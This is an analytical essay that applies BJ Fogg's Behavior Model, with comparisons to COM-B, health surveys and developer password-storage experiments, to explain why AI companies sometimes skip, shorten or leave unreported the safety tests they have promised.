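# Fogg's Behavior Model and the gap between AI developers' safety commitments and their practice

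## Fogg's Behavior Model and the gap it is asked to explain

Fogg's Behavior Model is a theory of why a person does or doesn't do something at a given moment. BJ Fogg, a behaviour scientist who founded the Behavior Design Lab at Stanford University, set it out in *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009), a conference paper for people who design technology meant to change what its users think or do. According to the model, a person acts only when three things coincide: the person wants to act (motivation), finds the action easy enough (ability) and encounters a cue to do it now (a prompt). On the model's website, Fogg Behavior Model, Fogg describes it as universal, valid for all ages and cultures, and says more than 1,900 academic publications refer to it.

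AI companies are a hard case for Fogg's model. The large developers have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities. Sometimes a company skips a test, cuts it short, or runs it and leaves the result out of its published report. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, interviewees readily described a gap between their companies' principles and practices.

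It is puzzling when a company fails to keep a safety commitment, because it wrote the commitment itself and usually employs people who know how to do the work. The obvious explanation is commercial pressure, which in Fogg's terms is a problem of motivation. His model allows two other explanations, which call for different remedies. The people responsible may want to run a safety test but lack the time, which is a problem of ability. Or they may have both the motivation and the time, but nobody prompts them to run the test when it is due.

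### The promise, the test and the report

A published commitment is a company's public statement that it will carry out a safety practice, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have each published a safety framework, a document that ties the release of a model to risk thresholds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on measuring how much models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, lists these frameworks and notes that they differ substantially in how they define and test for those thresholds.

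Whether a company has broken a promise depends partly on how the promise was worded. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to the frameworks, counts a sentence as a commitment if the company (or a named role inside it) is the grammatical subject and the verb either commits it to something or describes a current practice. The rule accepts "will" and "must", but also "aim", "may", "could" and "consider". It includes conditional promises ("if X, we will Y") and excludes reports of past evaluations. This is a sensible rule for tracking edits to a document, but it is too broad for deciding whether a company broke its word, since a developer that "may consider" outside testing and then decides against it has broken nothing. The cases that need explaining are those in which the company promised something definite.

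The codebook also sorts promises about testing by what they specify: which dangers the company will test for, when it must test and what threshold it will apply to the results, which method it will use, whether outsiders will take part, what it will publish, and what it must do after a bad result. A company can keep some of these promises and break others.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review that the UK government commissioned, recommends capability evaluations "to assess potentially dangerous behaviours", as quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. How much they find depends heavily on who they are, as *Security practices in AI development* (2025)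 points out, and repeating the exercise may not widen its coverage if the company assembles the team in the same way as before. A company can therefore say it red-teamed a model whether hostile specialists spent a month on the work or friendly colleagues spent an afternoon.

Developers report a model's safety tests in a system card, which some companies call a model card. Outsiders depend on these cards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which lays out indicators of safety capacity, names them and the reports of safety institutes as the sources for red-team results. If a card contains no result for a promised test, the developer may have skipped the test or run it without reporting the result. Those are different behaviours, probably by different people, and an explanation of one need not apply to the other. Incomplete reporting is common. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework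 for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the developers of STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, found no model report that met all the criteria.

### Motivation, ability and prompt

Fogg divides motivation into three pairs. Pleasure and pain act immediately, with little thought. Hope and fear concern what a person expects to happen later. Social acceptance and rejection concern what other people will think. For an engineer at an AI company, these might be the fun of breaking a system, the fear of releasing something dangerous, and the good opinion of colleagues who want to ship soon. Wanting those colleagues' approval can easily work against safety testing.

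Motivation also fluctuates. In The Brainfluence Podcast's *Tiny Habits with BJ Fogg* (2020), Fogg describes a patient who fully intends to floss every day while the hygienist explains why it matters. Three or four days later, the patient's motivation has dropped, which the patient did not expect. If one treats a company as a person, which is a large assumption, a published commitment can follow the same pattern. Executives sign it when safety is the topic of the day, but the test falls due in the last week before a launch.

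Ability in Fogg's sense depends mostly on how simple an action is, and *A behavior model for persuasive design* breaks simplicity into six elements: time, money, physical effort, mental effort (Fogg's phrase is "brain cycles"), social deviance and non-routine. Social deviance means going against what other people expect, and non-routine means doing something unfamiliar. Fogg compares the six to links in a chain, which fails at its weakest point. How simple an action is depends on the person's scarcest resource at the moment of the prompt. A team with plenty of computing power and expert staff but only two days left before release has low ability to run a five-day test. More computing power would help only if it shortened the test.

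Fogg treats social deviance as a factor in ability, but the same social pressure can also affect motivation. Suppose that running a test would require an engineer to delay a release the rest of the team wants. In Fogg's model, going against the team is social deviance, which lowers the engineer's ability to test. It also risks social rejection, which lowers the motivation to test. Fogg gives no rule for deciding which factor the pressure belongs to. This is a small flaw for someone designing an app, but a larger one for someone trying to determine whether a company's staff were unable or unwilling to run a test.

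A prompt is whatever tells a person to do the thing now. Fogg called it a trigger until late 2017, as he explains on the page *Prompts tell people to "do it now!"*, and many researchers still use the old word. He distinguishes three types:

- A spark adds motivation, for somebody who is able to act but does not much want to.
- A facilitator makes the action easier, for somebody who wants to act but finds it hard.
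- A signal only reminds, for somebody who is already willing and able.

An automatic message that a new version of a model is ready for testing is a signal. Adding a working test script makes the message a facilitator, while adding an account of a rival's public embarrassment makes it a spark.

Fogg's model plots motivation on the vertical axis of a graph and ability on the horizontal, with a curved line called the activation threshold running across it. A prompt leads to the behaviour if a person's motivation and ability together place them above the line, and fails if they are below it. The line curves because more motivation can make up for less ability, and vice versa. People will do something hard if they want to badly enough, or something they hardly care about if it is easy enough. In The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #581*, Fogg calls this relationship "compensatory" and adds that motivation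 must be above zero even for a very easy action.

### Finding the missing factor

The model can also be used to diagnose why a behaviour isn't happening, but Fogg insists that somebody first state exactly what the behaviour is. In the Brainfluence interview, he says that managers tell their staff to "stay in constant contact" with clients, and the staff have no idea what they should do. He tells Abrahams (2023), who teaches communication at Stanford, that reading more is an outcome, whereas reading a particular book in a particular chair is a behaviour. By this standard, "run the biological-misuse test on the release version by Thursday and send the results to the head of safety" is a behaviour, but "we test our models responsibly" is not. A commitment can therefore fail because it doesn't specify a behaviour, whether or not anyone is motivated to keep it.

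The search itself starts with the prompt, then moves to ability, and ends with motivation, an order that most people would reverse. The One You Feed's *Behavior Change Components* (2020), a coach's article, quotes the relevant passages from Fogg's book *Tiny Habits* and adds the example of a husband who fails to put the rubbish out on Thursday night. His wife could conclude that he doesn't care about the family, or she could try a note on the lid of the bin. Fogg starts with the prompt and ability because a prompt is easy to add and a task is often easy to simplify. He leaves motivation until last because it is complicated and unreliable, and starting with it tends to end in blame.

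Fogg also warns against relying on information to change behaviour. He told Abrahams that people have assumed for decades that facts change attitudes and attitudes change behaviour, but that neither link is dependable. If he is right, circulating a safety policy to all staff should do little by itself.

When a prompt is in place and the behaviour still does not occur, Fogg's advice is to make the task easier before trying to increase people's motivation. Research on AI companies gives this some support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of empirical studies, reports that several of them recommend responsible AI tools that fit into developers' existing routines with minimal extra work. Tools from academic labs often don't fit, because their inventors evaluate them in isolation from real development work. But the same review cites research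 on companies that adopt ethical practices only when doing so suits the business, and better tools might not change what those companies do.

Fogg's maxims point to the same limit. He tells designers to help people do what they already want to do, and says that somebody with no real wish to cut down on screen time is not a customer for his lab's screen-time tool. The advice to simplify first therefore assumes some willingness, which may be absent. An engineer at an e-commerce platform, interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming for generative AI, said the firm would not be the least compliant company on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". The engineer explained that the firm puts its shareholders first because regulators are unlikely to single it out.

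### One engineer and one red-team test

Suppose an engineer has to decide on Tuesday whether to red-team a model that the company plans to release on Friday. The company promised this test in its safety framework, and a release checklist prompts the engineer to run it. Suppose also that the engineer's motivation and ability are each scored from 0 to 10, and that a prompted engineer runs the test whenever motivation times ability is at least 24.

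The scores, the number 24 and the multiplication are all invented. Fogg's axes have no units, and he says in the Art of Manliness interview that B=MAP, his shorthand for the theory, is "a model, not an equation". Multiplying the scores is only a way to imitate the shape of his curve.

The engineer cares about safety and likes finding flaws, so motivation is 6. Ability is only 3, because the test takes most of a week to set up and time is the scarcest resource. The product is 18, and the engineer skips the test despite the reminder. The table shows how various changes would affect this result.

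| Situation | Motivation | Ability | Product | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 6 | 3 | 18 | Yes | Skipped |
| Easier tooling | 6 | 5 | 30 | Yes | Run |
| Stronger motivation | 8 | 3 | 24 | Yes | Run |
| Easier tooling, but no reminder | 6 | 5 | 30 | No | Skipped |
| Easiest possible test, little motivation | 2 | 10 | 20 | Yes | Skipped |

Software that generates the attacks automatically could produce the second row. The third might follow if the engineer's manager made it clear that a missed test would count against the team. Either change is enough, which makes the original failure hard to diagnose. If the company buys the software and the engineer starts running the tests, that doesn't show that ability was the missing factor, because a stricter manager would have had the same effect. In the first row the engineer has both motivation and ability, but not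 enough of the two combined. Fogg's statement that a behaviour fails because at least one element is missing fits an absent prompt much better than it fits this case.

The last row shows where simplification stops working. An engineer or manager who scores 2 for motivation skips even a test that takes almost no effort.

The same arithmetic accounts for shortened tests. A two-hour version of the red-team exercise is a different behaviour from the full one, and an easier one. If it scores 5 for ability, the engineer does it on Tuesday afternoon and marks the test as done. Fogg would normally count this as a success, because his method for building habits is to shrink a behaviour until it is almost effortless, starting with flossing one tooth. For a safety test, however, the smallest version may be the failure that needs explaining.

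Fogg's safeguard is that a well-chosen behaviour must have an effect, as well as being something the person wants to do and can do. He doubts, for instance, that walking 10,000 steps a day does much for weight loss. For red-teaming, this means that an easier test has to involve less work with the same coverage. Cutting the coverage would also make the test easier, but the company would no longer be running the test it promised.

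Leaving a finished test out of the system card needs its own scores, probably for a different person. Adding the results takes little time or money, but someone may have strong reasons not to publish a bad result. So if a developer ran a test and omitted it, low motivation is a more natural first guess than low ability, though outsiders couldn't tell low motivation from a forgotten handover between two teams.

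### What would count as an explanation

Whenever an engineer skips a test, one can use Fogg's model to say afterwards that motivation, ability or the prompt fell short, and no fact about the case could prove this wrong. To explain the gap between promise and practice, the model has to do more than fit cases after the fact.

An investigator would need to name the behaviour and the person in advance, then assess the three factors without looking at whether the test took place. Some of this is feasible. The investigator can count the working days between the final version of a model and its release, check whether anyone asked for the test, and question staff about their priorities before the deadline. If Fogg's model is right, skipped tests should go with low scores. An intervention aimed at one factor would provide stronger evidence. For example, a new reminder should help teams that had none,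 but not teams that already ignored one. Health researchers have made a start by measuring Fogg's factors in surveys, but nobody can locate the threshold from a survey.

Comparisons within one company could also be revealing. If a team finds time to test how well a product performs but no time that same week to test how it might cause harm, a general shortage of time is a poor explanation. The difference must lie in how hard the safety tests are, who asks for them, or how much anyone wants the results. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) hints at the last of these, since it found that developers of AI agents were more motivated to address risks to product success than risks whose remedies competed with that success.

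Fogg's model should also do something better than rival models. The best known of these, COM-B, treats behaviour as depending on capability, opportunity and motivation, where opportunity covers a person's physical and social surroundings. *DASP* (2022) used it to diagnose why developers fail to adopt software security practices. The explanation must also apply to the right person. The executive who signs a commitment, the engineer who runs the test, the manager who sets the release date and the editor of the system card may be four different people, and an account of one individual's motives can miss what happens between them. *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (2026) criticises purely individual models of security behaviour at work on similar grounds.

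### Applications to people who build software

No published study appears to have applied the whole of Fogg's model to the people who test AI models at the companies that build them. The closest precedent is a paper on data scientists, *Behavior Matters*, in which Dong, Patil and colleagues (2024) argue that technical fixes for biased models leave out the people who introduce the bias. They liken such fixes to making a safer cigarette instead of helping the smoker quit. Their proposal combines Fogg's model with COM-B and the Theoretical Domains Framework, a more detailed list of 14 areas that influence behaviour. A designer first identifies the problematic behaviour and the one that should replace it, then asks which factors sustain the problem, works out what psychological mechanism might change them, and picks a technique that uses that mechanism.

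Two invented scenarios illustrate the approach. In one, Maggie, a researcher, works with a team building a model to approve loans. She judges that the team has the technical skill but too little motivation to think about applicants whom the model might treat unfairly. So she adds true stories of rejected applicants to the top of the team's programming notebook, along with a box where the data scientists are to state their goals. In the other, Dylan, a quality-control specialist, wants his colleagues to design charts that farmers and students can follow as well as policymakers. He concludes that his colleagues lack either motivation or feedback from such readers, and designs a remedy for each.

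Dong and colleagues call this a vision paper, and they did not build Maggie's notebook or test it with data scientists. The paper is therefore very weak evidence that Fogg's model explains skipped safety work. It is more useful as a trial of whether the model's categories hold up in use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that Maggie's goal box might raise motivation, or might give an already motivated data scientist an opportunity to remember. In Fogg's vocabulary, it looks most like a plain prompt. Their smoking example is stranger, because they class a lower-risk cigarette as a trigger although it doesn't prompt anyone to act immediately.

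Dong and colleagues list when to interrupt a data scientist as an open problem. They suggest doing so at the end of each phase, when a fairness measure drops, or when someone spends less than an expected minimum of time on a necessary task. The last rule would transfer well to AI testing, where it would catch a shortened red-team exercise that a checklist records as done. They leave open how to measure whether these interruptions work, and whether a tool should ever punish data scientists as well as encourage them.

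Two newer applications of Fogg's model come close to this subject, one dealing with AI agents and the other with software developers. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) uses Fogg's three factors to organise ways of shaping AI agents. Training supplies the ability and the motivation, and the instructions in a user's request act as the trigger. The scheme does not cover the agents' developers. In *Privacy in ERP Systems*, Pang, Labunets and Gadyatskaya (2026) do study developers, but their topic is privacy. They interviewed seven developers and nine consultants and managers at one consultancy in the Netherlands, all of whom worked on the large business systems in which companies keep their accounts, payroll and customer records. European law requires such systems to collect no more personal data than they need and to build in privacy from the start, and the researchers asked what helps or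 hinders the staff in meeting these requirements.

The answers will sound familiar to anyone interested in safety testing. Developers named the law and company policy as strong motives, and one said that a colleague who ignored the law might lose their job. Another gave privacy training the lowest priority, saying, "I have other business to do and no time for that." Several interviewees assumed that the software vendor had already dealt with privacy. Some had never heard of privacy by design, the principle they were supposed to follow.

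Pang and colleagues first identified themes in the transcripts, then sorted them into motivation, ability and trigger. The model leaves a lot of room for judgment in this sorting. Company policy appears as both a motivation and a trigger, and clear guidelines could be a motivation or an ability. Pang and colleagues treat a conflict between privacy and business goals as an obstacle to ability, though many readers would see a clash of motives. They report very high agreement between coders (0.971 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but that figure comes from applying the themes to two transcripts, so it does not show that two people would independently assign the themes to the same Fogg factor.

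The study also relies on what people at a single firm said about their own work, and it cautions that volunteers may care more about privacy than their colleagues do. Even so, one developer's remark shows the risk of inferring motives from conduct. This developer kept stored data to a minimum, as the law requires, and gave the reason: "Not because of privacy but more because of the database size."

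## Health surveys that measured the model's factors

Health researchers have asked people how motivated and able they were to do something, and separately whether they had done it. The answers can therefore contradict Fogg's model, which can't happen when an observer infers people's motives from their conduct. Sohail Agha, a public health researcher, and collaborators did much of this work. The behaviours they studied are very different from AI testing, though some, such as getting a vaccine, are also things people put off even when they approve of them.

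### Four surveys in three countries

In *Use of a Practitioner-Friendly Behavior Model to Identify Factors Associated with COVID-19*, Agha (2022) brought together surveys of four behaviours. Two of the surveys used a single question for each factor. Nigerian health workers rated how important the COVID-19 vaccine was for their health and how easy it was to get. Only "very important" counted as high motivation, and only "very easy" as high ability. Women in India answered similar questions about iron folate, a supplement against anaemia.

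The other two surveys were not designed with Fogg's model in mind, so Agha sorted their questions under Fogg's headings (a complaint that condoms smell bad went under motivation, and their price went under ability) and gave one point for each favourable answer. Married men in Pakistan could score up to 14 for motivation and 15 for ability, and young women in Nigeria up to 23 and 18. Agha counted the top quarter on each scale as high.

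The table gives the share of people in each group who reported the behaviour. The last column compares the odds for people high on both factors with the odds for people high on neither, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education.

| Survey | People | Behaviour | High on neither | High on one | High on both | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian health workers, 2021 | 496 | At least one COVID-19 vaccination | 25% | 56% | 89% | 26.6 |
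| Married men in urban Pakistan, 2009 | 617 | Condom use at last sex with wife | 7% | 25% | 44% | 35.3 |
| Women in two Indian states, 2020 | 1,136 | Recent use of iron folate | 13% | 28% | 64% | 9.4 |
| Nigerian women aged 14–24, 2018 | 618 | Current use of modern contraception | 14% | 44% | 61% | 7.9 |

An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio between the rates themselves. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among health workers high on both factors, 89.4% had had a dose, so the odds were about 8.4. Among those high on neither, 24.8% had, so the odds were about 0.33. The odds were some 26 times as high in the first group, but the vaccination rate was only 3.6 times as high. There is more reason for caution about the Pakistani ratio. The raw percentages give a ratio of about 11, while the published ratio of 35 comes from a statistical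 model that allows for repeated interviews with the same men, which tends to produce larger ratios. The margin of error for the published ratio runs from 15 to 83.

Even so, the differences in all four surveys are in the direction the model predicts and are far too large to be due to chance. They support the modest claim that people who want to do something and find it easy are more likely to do it, which most theories of behaviour would also predict.

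The exceptions are harder to interpret. A quarter of the health workers who were high on neither factor had received a dose, but that group includes people who called the vaccine only "important", so some of them may have been above Fogg's activation threshold. More than half of the Pakistani men who were high on both factors had not used a condom. Perhaps nothing prompted them, but Agha's analysis cannot show whether this is so. The Pakistani and Indian surveys included questions about advertising, and people who had seen it had about twice the odds of acting. But Agha treated exposure to advertising as a background characteristic, like age, and did not check whether motivated and able people failed to act without it.

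### Which came first, the answer or the behaviour?

Three of the four surveys questioned each person only once, so the behaviour could have shaped the answers. Somebody who has already had a vaccine knows where to get it and has a reason to call it important. This may have happened in a later survey of 957 Nigerians, *Behavioral Insights from Vaccine Adoption in Nigeria* (Agha, Nsofor and colleagues, 2024). It found that people who complained of the physical effort of getting a COVID-19 vaccine were more likely to have had one, the reverse of what Fogg's model predicts. The researchers suspect that these people learned about the effort by making the trip. That is plausible, but the behaviour could also have shaped the answers that did fit the model.

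The choice of questions is a less obvious problem. Agha, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding how social norms affect modern contraceptive use*, had already analysed the survey of 618 young Nigerian women. They started with 32 questions about motivation and 25 about ability, then dropped the 16 that showed no significant link with contraceptive use. Agha's table of results for these women uses the 23 and 18 that remained. A scale built from questions already known to track a behaviour is bound to track it. One of the ability questions, "Do you carry condoms with you?", comes close to asking about the behaviour itself, since 64% of the women using modern contraception relied on condoms.

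All four surveys also depend on what people said they had done, on subjects some would not be fully truthful about. The results still count, but Agha was working at Fogg's laboratory at Stanford, so it would help if other people repeated them. Agha recommends running experiments.

### People who were high on only one factor

Agha first divided people into four groups by high or low motivation and ability. In every survey, people with high motivation and low ability acted about as often as people with low motivation and high ability, so Agha merged those two groups, leaving three, and did not publish their separate rates.

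In all four surveys, people who scored high on only one of motivation and ability did much better than people who scored high on neither. A high score on one factor therefore helps even when the other is lower, which fits Fogg's claim that the two can make up for each other.

That doesn't show a trade-off, though. Fogg's curve implies that somebody who finds a task harder needs a certain amount of extra motivation, and tracing the curve would require finer scores than "high" and "low". The similarity between the two groups may also depend on where Agha set the cutoff. If only the top tenth had counted as highly motivated, that group might well have done better than the other.

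The results fit about as well with a simpler idea, that each factor raises the chance of acting even without the other. Among the health workers, vaccination was 31 percentage points higher with one high factor than with none, and another 33 points higher with both. Among the Pakistani men, each increase was about 19 points. The second increase was much larger than the first only in India (36 points against 15), as one would expect if the factors worked mainly in combination. Among the young Nigerian women, the second increase was smaller (18 points against 30).

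Agha warns practitioners not to merge the two groups when they design a remedy, because people who are willing but find the task hard need something different from people who find it easy but don't care. The same would apply to two engineering teams that skip the same safety tests, if one finds the tests hard and the other finds them easy but doesn't care.

### Advertising as a prompt

Agha and Nsofor (2025), in *HPV vaccine uptake among adolescent girls in Nigeria*, came closer to measuring a prompt. They asked 4,830 caregivers of girls aged 9 to 17 whether the girl had been vaccinated against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and whether they had seen or heard any message about the vaccine in the past three months. Among caregivers who recalled a message, 70% reported a vaccination, compared with 19% of those who recalled none.

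Motivation and ability made more difference among people without a message than among people with one, at least in relative terms. If these messages were the only prompts, Fogg's model would predict that neither made any difference in the group without a message, because nobody there would act, however willing and able.

| Caregivers | Vaccinated, no message recalled | Vaccinated, message recalled |
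|---|---|---|
| Lower motivation | 12% | 64% |
| High motivation | 26% | 76% |
| Lower ability | 14% | 62% |
| High ability | 37% | 81% |

Among caregivers who recalled no message, those with high motivation had double the vaccination rate of those with less, and those with high ability had nearly triple the rate of those with less. Agha and Nsofor found the same pattern after adjusting for education, age and other characteristics, and called it counterintuitive. Recalling a message was associated with a vaccination rate roughly 50 percentage points higher, whether or not the caregiver was highly motivated, and the difference was slightly smaller for caregivers with high ability. Fogg's model predicts that prompts should do more for people who are willing and able, because prompts fail below the activation threshold.

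Prompts other than advertising could explain part of this. Agha, Nsofor and Zeng (2026), in *Evaluating a Behavioral Insights–Informed Social Media Campaign to Increase HPV Vaccination*, report that Nigeria first offered the vaccine through schools, in October 2023 and May 2024. Abuja, where 64% of the 2025 study's caregivers lived, joined in May. That study's survey took place in October and November 2024 and asked only about the previous three months, so a caregiver who agreed to a vaccination at school in May could count as having received no prompt.

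The messages may also have done more than remind people. In Fogg's terms, a message that gives a clinic's address is a facilitator, and a cancer survivor's story is a spark. Either could have influenced a caregiver when it arrived, even though a survey months later did not detect the effect.

Agha and Nsofor nevertheless count their results as support for Fogg's model, because the regression term that combines motivation, ability and exposure to messages was 2.30, well above 1. But for a caregiver who is high on both motivation and ability, that term must be multiplied by the terms for motivation with exposure (0.65) and ability with exposure (0.41), which gives about 0.61. Exposure to a message was therefore associated with a smaller proportional rise in the odds of vaccination for these caregivers than for those who were high on neither. This is the opposite of what one would expect if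 all three factors had to coincide, but it does not refute that claim because of the unrecorded prompts.

The 2026 study is stronger evidence because it examined a deliberate attempt to change behaviour. A campaign placed advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in some Nigerian districts and trained pharmacists to talk to caregivers, while other districts served as a comparison. Agha and colleagues estimate that vaccination rose by about nine percentage points more in the campaign districts. The estimate depends heavily on adjustments for differences between the samples, as the raw gap was only two points. Motivation and ability also rose more where the campaign ran, but knowledge of the right age for vaccination did not, which fits Fogg's doubts about changing behaviour through information.

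However, the districts were not chosen at random, and the surveys before and after the campaign covered different people. The campaign also reminded caregivers, encouraged them and told them where to go at the same time, so its success cannot show which of these mattered or whether all three were needed.

### A diagnosis that cannot fail

A defender of Fogg's model can explain away almost any result by appealing to unrecorded prompts. If an engineer runs a test with no visible reminder, the defender can say there must have been a prompt that nobody noticed. Similarly, the defender can treat a skipped test as proof that a factor was missing. Both arguments invite the objection that the model is circular, because the only evidence for the diagnosis is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

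A good and standard reply is to measure the factors separately from the behaviour. The answers Agha's health workers gave could have turned out to be unrelated to whether they had been vaccinated. With separate measurement, a person who scores high on motivation and ability, receives a prompt and still doesn't act is a real counterexample to the model.

The health surveys did this only in part. Researchers asked separately about motivation and ability, but mostly after the event, and in at least one case they chose the questions with the outcome in view. None of the surveys included a full record of prompts. This gap might be the easiest to close at an AI company, because a release system can log every reminder it sends. Researchers could score engineers' motivation and ability at the start of a quarter and check at the end which tests had run.

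Researchers would still need to estimate the activation threshold from one group of engineers and then use it, unchanged, to predict what another group does. If they could place it wherever the results suggested, they could make most patterns fit the model.

### What COM-B separates

Careful measurement is less useful if one factor combines problems that need different remedies. Ability in Fogg's model can be criticised for this, and the model's best-known rival divides the conditions for behaviour differently. In *The behaviour change wheel*, Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) started from motivation and asked what else a person needs in order to act. They drew on a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists, which had settled on skills, a strong intention and the absence of insurmountable obstacles. They also drew on the old rule in American criminal law that a prosecutor must show means, motive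 and opportunity.

In the resulting model, COM-B, capability is a person's physical and mental capacity, including knowledge and skills. Motivation covers habits and emotions as well as conscious decisions. Opportunity is anything physical or social outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. The parts affect one another. For instance, an opportunity can increase motivation, and doing something can build the capability to do it again.

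The next table applies both models to an imaginary engineer who has not run a promised red-team test. The COM-B entries follow Michie and colleagues' definitions and a more detailed list in *A systematic review of influences on engagement with remote health interventions* (2025), which puts time, finances and social influences under opportunity.

| Obstacle | Fogg's model | COM-B |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer doesn't know how to attack the model | Ability | Capability |
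| The release date leaves too little time | Ability | Physical opportunity |
| There is no money for outside specialists | Ability | Physical opportunity |
| Colleagues resent anyone who delays a release | Ability or motivation | Social opportunity |
| Nobody asks for the test | Prompt | Opportunity |
| The engineer doesn't care about the result | Motivation | Motivation |

Fogg's model can put the first four obstacles under ability. Training would remove the first but not the next two, which depend on whoever sets the schedule and the budget. Whether lacking the authority to change a schedule counts as low ability is a separate question. An investigator using COM-B has to ask whether the obstacle lies in the engineer or in the engineer's surroundings. That is valuable in a company, where "low ability" can easily sound like criticism of someone who had too little time.

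Unlike Fogg's model, however, COM-B has no separate category for prompts. It therefore puts a team that has time and money but forgets the test under the same heading as a team that has neither. Fogg's model is more useful for diagnosing a forgotten test. *Psychosocial Correlates of Sedentary Behavior Reduction Readiness Relevant to Zero-Time Exercise* (2026) treats the two models as complementary, with COM-B describing the wider conditions for a behaviour and Fogg's model describing the moment it starts.

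Social pressure is the hardest factor to fit into Fogg's model. According to the 2024 vaccine survey by Agha and colleagues, Fogg left social deviance out of later versions of ability, possibly because social norms affect behaviour in complicated ways. Researchers in the 2021 contraception study tested where norms belong in the model. Women who reported stronger norms against premarital sex and contraception were less likely to use contraception. This link remained significant when the researchers controlled for motivation, but not when they controlled for ability, so they concluded that norms may work through ability.

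The evidence for that is weak. The two estimates barely differ, and the ability scale already included questions about persuading a partner and talking to parents, which measure social pressure as much as ability. In COM-B, much of this would already fall under social opportunity.

In the paper that introduced COM-B, Michie and colleagues tested whether two people using their wider framework would classify the same policies in the same way, and found 88% agreement on an English tobacco strategy and 79% on obesity guidance. They did not show that COM-B predicts behaviour any better. An investigator who infers a missing opportunity from a missing behaviour is reasoning in a circle, as with Fogg's factors.

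Michie and colleagues do, however, describe a problem with using surveys to settle such questions. In one study they discuss, only worry about harming the relationship with the patient explained why some family doctors advised smokers to quit more often than others. A designer who relied on that result might try to change the worry and overlook what Michie and colleagues point out, that doctors in general were short of time, had few cues to raise the subject and got little reward for doing so. A factor that hardly varies cannot explain differences between people, even if it holds all of them back. If every team at an AI company has too little time before a release, a survey of those teams will find no link between time and skipped tests.

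## Experiments that prompted or paid programmers

When a factor hardly varies, researchers can run an experiment and vary it themselves. The most useful such experiments with programmers concern a routine job, storing users' passwords. A careful programmer stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can practically turn back into the original. Random characters (a salt) are added before scrambling so that two people with the same password get different hashes. If passwords are stored unhashed, anyone who steals the database can read them all.

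### Who was asked, and what they handed in

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to finish the registration page of an imaginary social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, the ready-made code programmers build on, and did not mention security. In each half, some students used Spring, which includes functions for secure storage, and the rest used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which requires programmers to write their own. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, ten for each combination of instructions and framework.

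Many students said they would have taken more care for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers online (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They again asked only some of them for security. All the freelancers used JSF, and some were offered €100 and others €200.

The table shows how many people in each group stored the passwords as hashes, even weak ones, in their first submission. It leaves out one freelancer who suspected that the job was a study.

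| Participants | What else varied | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | JSF | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Students | Spring | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Freelancers | €100 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 11 |
| Freelancers | €200 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

The request clearly made a difference in both experiments. The framework did not help students who had not been asked, since all ten who had Spring's security functions available left them unused. This fits Fogg's claim that making a task easier achieves nothing without a prompt. Among the students who tried to store passwords securely, every Spring user scored 6 out of 7 for quality, while JSF users scored between 2 and 6. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But Naiakshina (2020) added 36 company developers in her thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!*, and found that both the request and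 the framework had significant effects. The company developers did better than the students overall, and a request still helped them.

Of the 21 freelancers who were not asked for secure storage, 14 submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, compared with 3 of the 21 who were asked. Another five of those who were asked used a method that doesn't protect stored passwords properly, such as Base64, which only rewrites the text in a different set of characters. Only five of the 21 who were asked reached 6 points, the level the researchers treat as good industry practice, compared with two of the 21 who were not. The request got more freelancers to try to protect passwords, but it did much less to improve the quality of their work. One freelancer answered a follow-up request with "Sure, it's a piece of cake" and ten minutes later sent a version that used MD5, an outdated hash, without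 a salt. An engineer whose manager reminds them about a red-team exercise could similarly respond with quick but inadequate work.

### What the money bought

Eleven of the 22 freelancers paid €200 stored passwords securely at the first attempt, compared with 6 of the 20 paid €100. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Naiakshina and colleagues warn that groups this small could reveal only large effects. They recommend studying the effect of pay again.

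The experiment's design is a bigger problem than its numbers. The researchers paid a fee for the whole job and required only that the page worked, so a freelancer who left the passwords readable earned as much as one who protected them. In Fogg's model, motivation is specific to a behaviour, and the extra €100 gave freelancers a reason to take the job but not to hash passwords. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether paying for security would produce it.

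Pay did affect who took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 14 of 20 freelancers accepted €200 but only 11 of 31 accepted €100. Some seem to have regarded security as extra work that deserved extra pay, and one asked for another €20 to add it. This slightly weakens the main comparison, because freelancers who disliked security work or doubted they could do it may have turned down the offers that mentioned it, so that those who accepted were more willing or able from the start. The student experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the students signed up before they knew the task, and its result was at least as strong.

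A better test would reward the safety work itself. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory of how rewards affect developers who explain and justify their decisions without being told to, for example by documenting them. The paper describes research in progress and contains no experiment. According to the theory, rewards should make these developers feel more competent and more free to choose, and so enjoy the work more, while sanctions should do the opposite. The evidence for these links comes from older research on motivation in other settings.

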